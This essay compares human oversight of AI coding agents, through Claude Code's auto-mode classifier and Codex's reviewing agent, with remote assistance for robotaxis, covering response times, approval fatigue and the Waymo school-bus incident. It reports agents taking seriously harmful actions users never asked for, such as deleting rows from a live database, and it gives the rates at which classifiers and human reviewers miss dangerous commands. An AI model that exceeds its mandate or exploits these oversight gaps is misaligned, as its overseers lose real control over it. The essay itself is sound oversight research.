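Most actions never reach the classifier. A user's rule allowing or forbidding an action usually settles whether the agent can take it. Claude Code also lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions. The classifier judges most of the remaining actions, such as shell commands and connections to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

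If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return. Some requests still go directly to the user, including any action for which the user has set an "ask" rule. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode automatically approves the tool for multiple-choice questions.

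Anthropic made the change partly because users approved 97% of permission prompts, many apparently by reflex. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A plan is a much wider request than a prompt to run one command, because the user has to judge whether the proposed work is the right work to do.

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a similar change as an option in Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can act freely, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but a separate reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way forward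 in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Those three requests are probably harder than the average of the original 720, because a reviewer has refused the action and the agent has found no alternative. The same thing seems to have happened with Motional's robotaxis, where stationary obstacles now cause few of the requests. In both settings, developers automated narrow requests first, so a larger share of the requests that still reach people is probably open-ended.

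The shift is probably less clear-cut for Claude Code. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also discourages Claude from pausing to ask for clarification, unless the user's instructions explicitly depend on such questions. Some open-ended requests may disappear along with the permission prompts, leaving the agent to guess. The February figures are too old to show how many.

Not all the permission prompts were narrow, either. In an early test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, Anthropic's classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a proposed code change tidied, but has not said that the agent may overwrite the code's shared history. The difficult part of an approval was determining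 the user's intention, which a classifier has to infer from the same few messages.

When the classifier does block an action, the user must reply with more than a click on "yes". In Anthropic's example, the blocked action is a force-push, a command that overwrites shared history. To lift the block, the user must name the branch as well as tell Claude "you can force-push". The user therefore has to know which branch is safe to overwrite, whereas they could approve an ordinary permission prompt without knowing this.

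### Customer service, finance and other office work

Agents are spreading beyond programming. The number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that growth was fastest outside software development. No breakdown comparable to Anthropic's exists for requests in other kinds of work, but there is some evidence of what people need to know.

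Customer service is the closest parallel to a pool of remote advisors. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its Chinese shopping site. An AI agent handled 11,069 chats while human workers supervised. Monitoring software passed 44.1% of the chats to a worker because the issue was beyond the agent's abilities, and another 8.6% because the customer was frustrated or doubtful. The worker stepped in first in 12.3%, and the agent finished the remaining 35% alone.

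The workers were remote freelancers who did not know the customers. They could look up the conversation and the customer's orders, and they followed decision trees that set out standard replies and actions for common problems. With these, they handled the technical problems about as well as colleagues who had dealt with similar chats from the start. Alibaba had made this easier by giving the agent only standardised issues, which made up less than 10% of all chats. The experiment therefore covers the part of customer service most like a robotaxi's requests. The AI system it used is now two years old.

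Commercial products are also designed to include more of the background in the request. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes the conversation history and relevant data to the human who takes over, and how Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole history in the same email thread. Responders who read this material learn much of the state of the work, but the documentation for the three products does not describe any check that they have understood it.

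Even a complete history may not contain the answer. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for messages between people and agents, a customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling one. The agent can list both orders as options for a staff member, but if the customer hasn't said which one they mean, even a well-trained staff member with the full history has to ask or guess.

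Some questions require authority to answer, even when all the facts are on the screen. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 and then meets its first of $1,000 or more. The agent should ask, because no earlier decision covers the case. The screen may show the customer, the purchase and the amount, so almost anyone could form an opinion about the refund, but only some people are authorized to approve it. The paper doesn't specify whom the agent should ask.

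In finance, the missing fact is often somewhere else in the company. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent that deals with problem invoices, starting with those that lack a receipt for the goods. The agent can offer the user solutions based on what people did before. But the right solution for a given invoice depends on whether the goods arrived, and an accounts clerk may have to ask the warehouse.

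*Beyond LLM Wrappers* (2026) reports that finance teams using one such system often asked which records supported a recommendation, what assumptions it relied on and what the alternatives were. A request that only asked them to approve a payment would not have included this information.

Agents don't always ask for the information they lack. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who left some of their requirements unsaid. Most of the omissions were in tasks that involved finding information, yet only two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of those cases. Across all the models, 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, so anyone who had read the instructions could have answered them.

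Asking the right person may not help if the answer depends on records they haven't seen. In one of the benchmark's typical failures, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed.

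## How much longer does an answer take when the responder needs context?

A remote advisor can usually answer a robotaxi within seconds, or within about a minute if the scene is difficult. A responder who has to work out the background to an AI agent's question probably needs several minutes, and the question may go unread for hours before that. The robotaxi times come from company figures and laboratory studies. The evidence on open-ended requests is less direct, because most of it comes from studies of programmers who were not answering an AI agent.

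### What the robotaxi companies have disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how long a request waits before a person starts handling it (the pick-up time) and how long the vehicle then takes to carry out that person's instruction. None of the companies reported a pick-up time in their replies. Five gave transmission delays instead, either in their letters or in later messages to his office.

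| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US centres | About 150 milliseconds | Not published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | About 250 milliseconds | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to the car | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |
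| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Motional's figures differ by direction, probably because the car sends video and the advisor sends back only a short instruction. Even May Mobility's worst case adds only a second when doubled to allow for the return trip.

Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" is the only published figure for the time from request to advice, and it could mean five seconds or fifty. Waymo says in its letter that it assesses its advisors on handling time as well as correctness, so it presumably has much more exact numbers.

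The average may also make people look faster than they are. It measures the time until an advisor delivers advice, and Waymo's cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before that happens. The longer an advisor takes, the more time the car has to resolve the request itself, so some of the slowest answers are never delivered and aren't included in the average.

All seven companies also withheld how often their remote staff intervene. May Mobility argued that its rate changes too quickly for past results to be a guide, and that companies' numbers are not comparable. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Without these rates, the length of each answer is not enough to work out the total workload. Ten-second answers once a mile would take 1,000 seconds of staff time every 100 miles, while one two-minute answer every 100 miles would take 120 seconds.

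### Cruise's three seconds

The fullest public figures come from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. They emerged in November 2023, after Cruise had grounded its driverless cars following a collision that injured a pedestrian. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes CNBC's report that a car started a remote assistance session about once every four to five miles, and that sessions took up 2–4% of driving time. A spokesperson said staff answered more than 98% of sessions within 3 seconds.

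Some Slashdot readers took this to mean that a typical intervention lasted under 3 seconds. The company's other figures show that it almost certainly did not:

session length = share of time in sessions × miles between sessions ÷ speed

Cruise did not give an average speed, so suppose it was 10 miles per hour, including stops. A car would then take 24 minutes to cover four miles, and 2% of that is 29 seconds. Five miles would take 30 minutes, and 4% of that is 72 seconds. The average session would therefore have lasted about 29 to 72 seconds, or 19 to 48 seconds if the average speed was 15 miles per hour.

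"Answered" must mean something like answering a telephone, so the 3 seconds is the time taken to pick up. If 98% of sessions had finished within 3 seconds, the other 2% would have had to average more than 20 minutes to bring the overall average up to 29 seconds.

Even that reading is hard to reconcile with a statement by Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, that the car itself resolved many sessions "before the human even looks at things". If a person looked within 3 seconds, the car had very little time to do so. Perhaps many problems cleared up that quickly, or Cruise counted a session as answered once it had connected to a workstation.

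Session lengths also vary widely around the average. Vogt said that many sessions were quick confirmations that it was safe to proceed, while some took longer because staff had to guide the car through a tricky situation. If 80% of sessions took 10 seconds and the average was 45 seconds, the other 20% would average just over three minutes. Those proportions are invented, but they show that a company can truthfully say most of its requests take seconds even when its staff spend most of their time on the longer ones.

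### How quickly can a person understand a street?

Laboratory studies separate pick-up time more cleanly from the rest of the response time. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, by Nick, Käppler and Deml, 18 people with no stated experience of the job answered requests based on recorded videos of real streets. Timing ran from when a participant accepted a request to when they submitted an answer, so it included the time they took to get oriented, decide and enter the answer.

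Participants answered in one of three ways. They took 28 seconds on average when they only had to classify an obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object", 34 seconds when they drew a path for the car, and 36 seconds when they tapped a series of waypoints. The differences were not statistically significant, which is not surprising with so few people.

Pressing one of three buttons takes very little time, so participants must have spent most of the 28 seconds looking at the scene and deciding. A novice can therefore take nearly half a minute to answer a request even when it has only three possible answers.

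Participants answered faster as the session went on, probably partly because they had practiced with the equipment. They also saw the same six videos three times, so they were sometimes answering a question they had already solved. A working advisor would have far more practice with the tools and would rarely see the same street twice.

In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) gave 37 participants a harder task. They helped a simulated shuttle turn left across traffic at a junction where the signal link had failed, watching for a gap and pressing a button when the shuttle could go. On average this took 23 seconds with plain video and 28 seconds when the software drew boxes around the relevant road users. Individual decisions took between 7 and 94 seconds.

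Participants spent much of that time waiting for traffic, because between five and twelve vehicles passed in each lane before a gap appeared, and some gaps were too short to use. The task is also closer to driving than most of what Waymo asks. The results suggest some caution about treating speed as a measure of quality. Participants who decided faster had more collisions, and the boxes that slowed people down by about five seconds also cut collisions by more than half. Schrank and colleagues advise against giving remote assistants a time limit.

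A person whose attention was elsewhere needs a little longer. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research showing that drivers who have been looking away from the road need about 7 seconds to regain awareness of the situation. In Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024), a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds. Both comparisons with remote advisors are indirect, because these people were about to drive a vehicle, in person or remotely, not answer a question about one.

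Still, robotaxi companies can avoid much of this delay by limiting distractions where their advisors work. Waymo bans personal electronic devices from its operations floor, and May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing. Their advisors sit at a desk waiting for the next request, whereas most people who use an AI agent have started it so that they can do something else.

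### Getting back into a half-remembered project

The best-known evidence on orientation in software work is Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011), which analysed about 10,000 recorded programming sessions to see what people did when they returned to a task. Programmers started editing code within a minute in only about 10% of sessions, and started without first looking at other parts of the program in only about 7%. Parnin later put the usual delay before the first edit at 10 to 15 minutes.

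An AI agent's user faces a similar problem, but may need more or less time than the programmers in the study. The programmers had to regain enough understanding of the code to change it, while a user may only have to choose between two options, and the agent can summarise what it has done. But the programmers were returning to their own work. Someone who has left an agent alone for an hour may have to understand code they have never read. Some of the programmers were also no doubt reading email before they made an edit, so not all of that time was spent getting oriented.

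None of this includes the time to find facts that were never in the code. For a question like the one about the 412 billing accounts, even a developer who remembers the project perfectly might have to wait for someone in sales to find an old message, which adds that person's answer time to the developer's.

Interruptions also take up the responder's time after the answer. Iqbal and Horvitz, in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), logged what 27 office workers did on their computers. When an email or message alert drew people away, they spent nearly 10 minutes on average on the interruption and what followed from it. They then took another 10 to 15 minutes to return to focused work on the original task. By that measure, a question that takes one minute to answer could take up a quarter of an hour of the responder's time. A remote advisor whose job is to answer requests has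 no such task to resume.

Pick-up time for an open-ended request is harder to estimate. Code review is a rough parallel, since a programmer asks a particular colleague, who has other work, to judge a proposed change. Sadowski and colleagues reported in *Modern Code Review* (2018) that the median wait for a first response at Google was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. These times include waiting, reading and deciding. Large changes take longer to read, but a reviewer may also put them off until they have a free afternoon. So responders may take longer to pick up a request that needs a lot of context because they expect a long orientation time.

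This comparison is also indirect. A reviewer judges finished work, while an agent usually asks about work in progress. Google's staff in 2018 were also answering colleagues, and may have been less willing to keep them waiting than they would a program. Anthropic's study of why Claude Code stops doesn't measure how long people take to answer an agent, because each turn it sampled ends just before the wait begins.

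Based on the evidence, 10 to 15 minutes is a reasonable guess for how long it takes to answer a question when the responder has to get back into a project. A question that only asks which of two folders to use should take far less time. Answering the project question would take perhaps 20 to 45 times as long as an advisor takes to answer a question about a street, not counting the time the question sat unread.

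### Seventy advisors and 3,000 cars

A difference of that size matters most when many systems share a small number of people. In February 2026, Waymo had roughly 70 advisors on duty for roughly 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. It served six cities at the time. By November it was operating in 15, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, so the ratio may have changed.

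Waymo publishes neither its request rate nor its exact handling time, so this calculation relies on assumptions. If advisors spend half their time on requests, 35 of the 70 are busy at any moment. Together, those 35 handle 6,300 requests an hour if each request takes 20 seconds (180 per advisor), but only 140 if each takes 15 minutes (four per advisor).

The 20 seconds is somewhat shorter than the novices took in the laboratory, and the 15 minutes is at the upper end of Parnin's range for resuming a programming task. Figures from Cruise give some support to the assumption that advisors are busy half the time. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports that the company had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. With each car in a session 2–4% of the time, an assistant would have had between 0.3 and 0.8 sessions open on average. Vogt said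 that Cruise kept more staff than it needed on average so that it could cope with bursts.

Other handling times give results in between. The last column uses Waymo's fleet mileage, which was 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour averaged over day and night.

| Assumed handling time | Requests the team can handle per hour | Time between requests from one vehicle | Miles between requests |
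|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6,300 | 29 minutes | 3.8 |
| 30 seconds | 4,200 | 43 minutes | 5.7 |
| 1 minute | 2,100 | 1 hour 26 minutes | 11 |
| 5 minutes | 420 | 7 hours | 57 |
| 15 minutes | 140 | 21 hours | 170 |

If each request takes 20 seconds, Waymo's advisors could cope even if its cars requested help slightly more often than Cruise's did in 2023. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from the size of the team about how often the cars actually request help, since the same 70 people could be serving cars that need it every few miles or every few hundred.

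If each request took 15 minutes, Waymo would need 3,150 advisors on duty to handle 6,300 requests an hour, assuming advisors are busy half the time. That is more than one advisor per car, so using remote advisors would take more people than putting a driver in every car.

A few long requests can greatly reduce the team's capacity. If 1% of requests took 15 minutes and the rest took 20 seconds, the average would rise to about 29 seconds and capacity would fall from 6,300 requests an hour to about 4,400. At 5%, it would fall to about 2,000. This gives Waymo a practical reason to send collisions and police matters to its separate Event Response Team. Because that team's members are included in the 70, the real capacity for ordinary requests is lower than the table suggests.

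Long handling times lengthen pick-up time too, especially when only one person can answer. Suppose that someone runs several AI agents whose questions arrive at random, take 15 minutes each on average and fill half of that person's working time. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for this case, if handling times vary widely:

average wait = busy share ÷ (1 − busy share) × average handling time

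If questions fill half of the person's time, a question waits 15 minutes on average before the person gets to it, and so takes 30 minutes in all. If they fill 80%, the average wait is an hour. By contrast, in a pool of 70 interchangeable advisors who are busy half the time, the chance that a request finds nobody free is below one in a million. That advantage depends on requests arriving independently, which they did not when the power failed in San Francisco.

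Adding people therefore helps a robotaxi company much more than it helps the owner of an AI agent. Waymo can hire more advisors, but an agent's question may depend on someone who remembers why a company's billing system has duplicate records, and the company can't easily hire another person who does.

### When a slow answer matters

The harm a delay causes depends mainly on what the system is doing while it waits. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane holds up everyone behind it. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) simulated this at motorway road works where lane markings prohibited other vehicles from overtaking. If the remote operator neglected a car's request for too long, a traffic jam formed in its lane. Operators had 120 seconds to resolve all the requests they received.

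Suppose a lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour and nobody can get around the stopped car. After 20 seconds, about eight vehicles are waiting behind it. After 15 minutes there are 375, which at 7 metres each form a queue more than two and a half kilometres long. On most city streets drivers would find a way around well before then, but an ambulance might not have time to look for one.

The same car waiting at the kerb would inconvenience only its rider, so a safe fallback matters as much as a fast answer. If an Aurora truck pulls off the freeway because nobody has responded, the delivery will be late, but the truck won't block traffic.

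An AI agent seldom blocks anyone in this way. It can often work on another part of the task, and if it can't, its user may not mind the wait. When an agent asks a question at six in the evening and its user reads it at nine the next morning, the pick-up time is 15 hours. If the user then needs 15 minutes to understand the question, a better summary that halved those 15 minutes would shorten the total by less than 1%, far less than the agent would have saved by asking before the user went home.

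The better summary would still help, because it saves the user time. For an agent that can wait, orientation time mostly adds to the user's work, while pick-up time determines when the task gets finished. A robotaxi stopped in a live lane blocks the road for every extra second that either takes.

Some agents have deadlines. A customer may be waiting in a chat window, or the agent may be trying to fix a website that has gone down. An agent that has moved half of a company's records may leave two systems with inconsistent data until someone tells it how to continue. The 412 billing accounts could probably wait a few days while the agent moved the others, unless the company had to send invoices that night.

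## Why do people get simple questions wrong?

People can give wrong answers even to questions that need almost no background knowledge. The clearest robotaxi example is the wrong answer a person gave to a Waymo car's question about a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. In an experiment on AI agents, about a thousand people each had the chance to refuse one dangerous command, and most of them approved it.

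### The bus on East Oltorf Street

According to the NTSB, the bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side. The road has no central divider, so the oncoming Waymo car had to stop too. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

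The Waymo car, which had nobody in it, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed before an advisor in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the vehicle behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

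The behavior of the drivers of the other five vehicles is poor evidence that the question was hard. They were at the scene and probably had a better view than the advisor, but some may have seen the signals and ignored them. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Austin's school district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

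That headline goes further than the NTSB's preliminary notice, which records a wrong answer but gives no reason for it. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The investigation opened in January 2026, so that means 2027 or early 2028. Koopman also warns against trying to anticipate the NTSB's analysis. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the investigation now also includes an incident on 25 March.

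The notice doesn't describe what was on the advisor's screen or how long the advisor looked at it. The car's question also combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" is the correct reply if either half is false, so the answer alone doesn't show which half the advisor got wrong.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the advisor had a US driving licence and whether the video was out of date. Neither a missing licence nor delayed video seems a likely explanation. The Waymo advisors without US licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The usual delay to a US centre is a fraction of a second, which would hardly matter for a stationary bus with its stop arms out. A frozen or unclear picture could still have misled the advisor. Waymo has been running tests with the school district to better understand the buses'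 lighting patterns. A strobing light is dark for part of the time, though that wouldn't hide the stop arms.

The advisor's mistake also cannot explain the incidents of the previous autumn. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced them to a software change, after which the driving system would stop for a school bus, decide it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off again. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, so in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate.

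There is no public count of the later incidents that involved an advisor. Without an error rate for Waymo's advisors, we can't tell from one wrong answer how often they make this mistake.

### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic has published an error rate for permission prompts, as part of its case for letting a classifier review an agent's actions by default. To measure it, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, approving or refusing its actions. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it could not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

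Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

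If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers were not catching a kind of danger that the classifier missed. Another 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, after 50 prompts they were only slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. Anthropic doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands, so this comparison is rough.

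The test environment makes it hard to apply these figures to real work. The testers had no project of their own to lose and may not have known what a command would destroy. A developer has much more reason to read a command that would delete their own database. But people who know someone is evaluating them usually take more care, so the testers may have been more attentive than a developer working alone late in the day.

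It also matters that Anthropic ran the study, because it was about to make the classifier the default in its own product and it decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous. The 89% is hard to judge without knowing how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, since a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

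Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

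### Why users reject more plans than prompts

Anthropic interprets the gap between the 97% approval rate for permission prompts and the 39% rejection rate for plans as a sign that people examine plans more closely and click through prompts by reflex. The experiment supports the claim about prompts, but the approval rate alone does not, because careful reviewers would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine.

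The rejection rate for plans could be higher simply because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a plan is made up of separate decisions, and the user would object to each one with the same 3% probability as a single command:

chance of rejecting the plan = 1 − 0.97ⁿ, where n is the number of decisions

With 16 decisions, this comes to 39%. Real plans don't divide up so neatly, and people probably forgive small faults in a long plan. Still, the calculation shows that users could reject 13 times as many plans as prompts without being any more careful about plans.

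Rejecting a plan may also be milder than refusing a command, which usually means that the command should not run. A user who likes most of a plan might send it back with one change. Anthropic doesn't explain what it counts as a rejection.

People may well read plans more carefully, since there is more at stake and more to read, but we can't tell from these two rates. We could settle the question by planting a known fault in a plan and counting how many people notice it. Anthropic reports no such test, so there is no figure for plans to compare with the 13.6%.

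Many users skip the prompt for some commands, so the prompts they see are not a random sample of commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and about 62% had either turned on a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These settings should remove many of the most routine prompts, leaving a larger share that deserve a look. Users still approved 97% of the prompts they saw.

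### Does the number of prompts explain it?

Seeing many prompts in a row probably made the testers less careful, but it can't be the main reason they missed so many dangerous commands. They already failed to refuse about 83% of those that appeared early in a session.

Some of the decline may not be due to the prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how the study chose when the dangerous command would appear. If the position was random, the comparison between early and late commands is fairly sound, although it can't separate the effect of 50 prompts from plain tiredness. If it wasn't random, the testers who saw 50 prompts first may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

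Testers could have arrived with a habit of approving requests, having already clicked through thousands of prompts, cookie notices and software updates. That would explain the poor early results, but so would not caring about the project or not recognising the command as dangerous. The published figures don't separate these explanations. Asking the testers afterwards to pick out the dangerous command from a list would at least show whether they could recognise it.

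### People miss what they rarely see

People may also get simple questions wrong because what they are looking for is rare. Psychologists have studied rarity for much longer than anyone has studied permission prompts. Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are almost never there. In breast cancer screening, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women. Most laboratory search tasks, by contrast, include a target in at least half of the trials.

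The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people became far more likely to miss a target when targets were rare, a result now called the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes them as the first researchers in visual cognition to study this. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rarer can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more.

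Two things seem to change when targets are rare. People stop looking sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they will call something a target. Their ability to tell a target from everything else stays about the same. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions like these, shows why wanting more evidence can be reasonable:

evidence needed = (1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

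Here p is the share of cases that contain a target. The evidence is how many times more likely you would be to see what you see if it were a target than if it were not. If half of all commands were dangerous and both mistakes were equally bad, a person should refuse any command that looked even slightly more like a dangerous one than a harmless one. If only 2% were dangerous, the command would have to look 49 times more like a dangerous one than a harmless one.

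But the two mistakes aren't equally harmful. If approving a dangerous command does 49 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the threshold falls back to where it was. A careful database owner should therefore stay suspicious even when danger is rare, while a paid tester with nothing to lose has less reason to. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward. The testers' low stakes may explain some of their misses, but that doesn't mean real owners catch nearly everything.

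Song and Benjamin Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, come closest to studying a remote advisor's work. They reanalysed experiments in which drivers watched a third of a second of dashcam video and said whether it contained a hazard that needed an immediate response. Each experiment had 16 participants, except one with 32. When hazards appeared in 4% of the clips instead of 50%, people missed about twice as many. Even in the most dangerous quarter of the clips, people missed at least twice as many hazards when hazards were rare.

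Some of those misses were mistaken key presses. When hazards were rare, the miss rate for the most dangerous clips rose by 12 percentage points, but by only 6 in an experiment that let people correct their answer after pressing a key. A person who has pressed "no hazard" dozens of times in a row may press it again before they have finished judging the clip. Someone clicking "approve" seems prone to the same mistake. An advisor has time to look and can rewind the recording, which gives them more protection if they do so.

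The effect, measured by how dangerous a clip had to look before people called it a hazard, was less than half as large when they weren't told whether each answer was right. Claude Code's users fall between getting feedback and getting none. After an approval, the work usually carries on, which feels like confirmation that approving was right, but the damage from a bad command may not be noticed for days.

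Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which rarity affected radiologists and airport security officers in much the same way as novices. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though those errors must have other causes too, such as weapons that are hard to see on an X-ray.

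Even so, rarity alone probably can't explain Anthropic's result. The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, about twice the share that untrained people miss in laboratory searches for rare targets. People in those searches also knew what they were looking for, whereas nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look for dangerous commands, and they were presumably focused mainly on finishing the coding task.

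Whether rarity explains the Austin advisor's mistake depends on how often the right answer to the school bus question is "yes", which Waymo hasn't published. If cars mostly ask about buses that turn out to be parked or to have their signals off, an advisor gets used to answering "No", and the research on rare targets predicts that mistake. If cars mostly ask when they have already stopped for a bus that is loading, "yes" is the usual answer and rarity doesn't explain the mistake.

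### Trusting the machine

People may also approve an action because the system proposing it has been reliable so far. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all permission checks. Skipping them is sensible when the agent can reach only a throwaway test project, but reckless when it can reach a company's payment system. The figure doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't show whether users trusted the agent too much.

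Some evidence suggests that people adjust quickly to what a warning has meant in the past. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested a warning sound that played as a hazard developed in a road video. Participants took 0.28 seconds on average to respond in an experiment where every video contained a hazard, but 1.67 seconds in one where only half did. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the rarity of hazards may not explain the whole gap. If people treat permission prompts similarly, a prompt that has never preceded trouble will lose its effect as a warning.

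Trust explains the testers' behaviour better than the advisor's. Someone who approves a dangerous command is going along with the agent. In Austin, the car had already stopped for the bus, so an advisor who simply trusted the car's judgement would have been inclined to say "yes". The advisor may instead have trusted the car to reject a bad answer, as Waymo says it can, although the car acted on this one. An advisor who sees an answer as one input among several has less reason to double-check it. Nothing published so far shows whether this advisor saw it that way.

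### Would slowing people down help?

Enforced pauses have had mixed results in preventing careless errors, which suggests that speed is not the only cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes to the task that Jeremy Wolfe's group tried in order to improve the detection of rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts with many targets and telling people whether their answers were right, but it also produced more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues, however, cite other work in which forced delays did weaken the effect of rarity.

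A pause gives people time to look, but they may spend it thinking about something else. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for common and rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute the missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention. A distracted person can still answer a yes-or-no question, because it takes only a click. "Which of these three plans should we follow, and why?" is harder to answer without paying attention, though a distracted person could still pick the first plan and make up a reason. People can answer a narrow question quickly, but they still have to look carefully first.

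## How much do human answers to open-ended questions improve an agent's work?

When researchers remove a necessary fact from a task and let an AI agent ask for it, the agent usually recovers part of the performance it lost, and occasionally all of it. But in most of these experiments a second AI model supplies the answers, so they measure how much an instant, correct answer helps. A busy person's answer would probably help less.

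### Removing a fact and letting the agent ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote each report as a vague summary that left out details such as error messages and code samples. An agent then tried to fix the problem using the full report, the summary alone, or the summary plus answers to its questions. GPT-4o also played the person who had filed the report, and either answered from the full text or replied that it didn't have the information.

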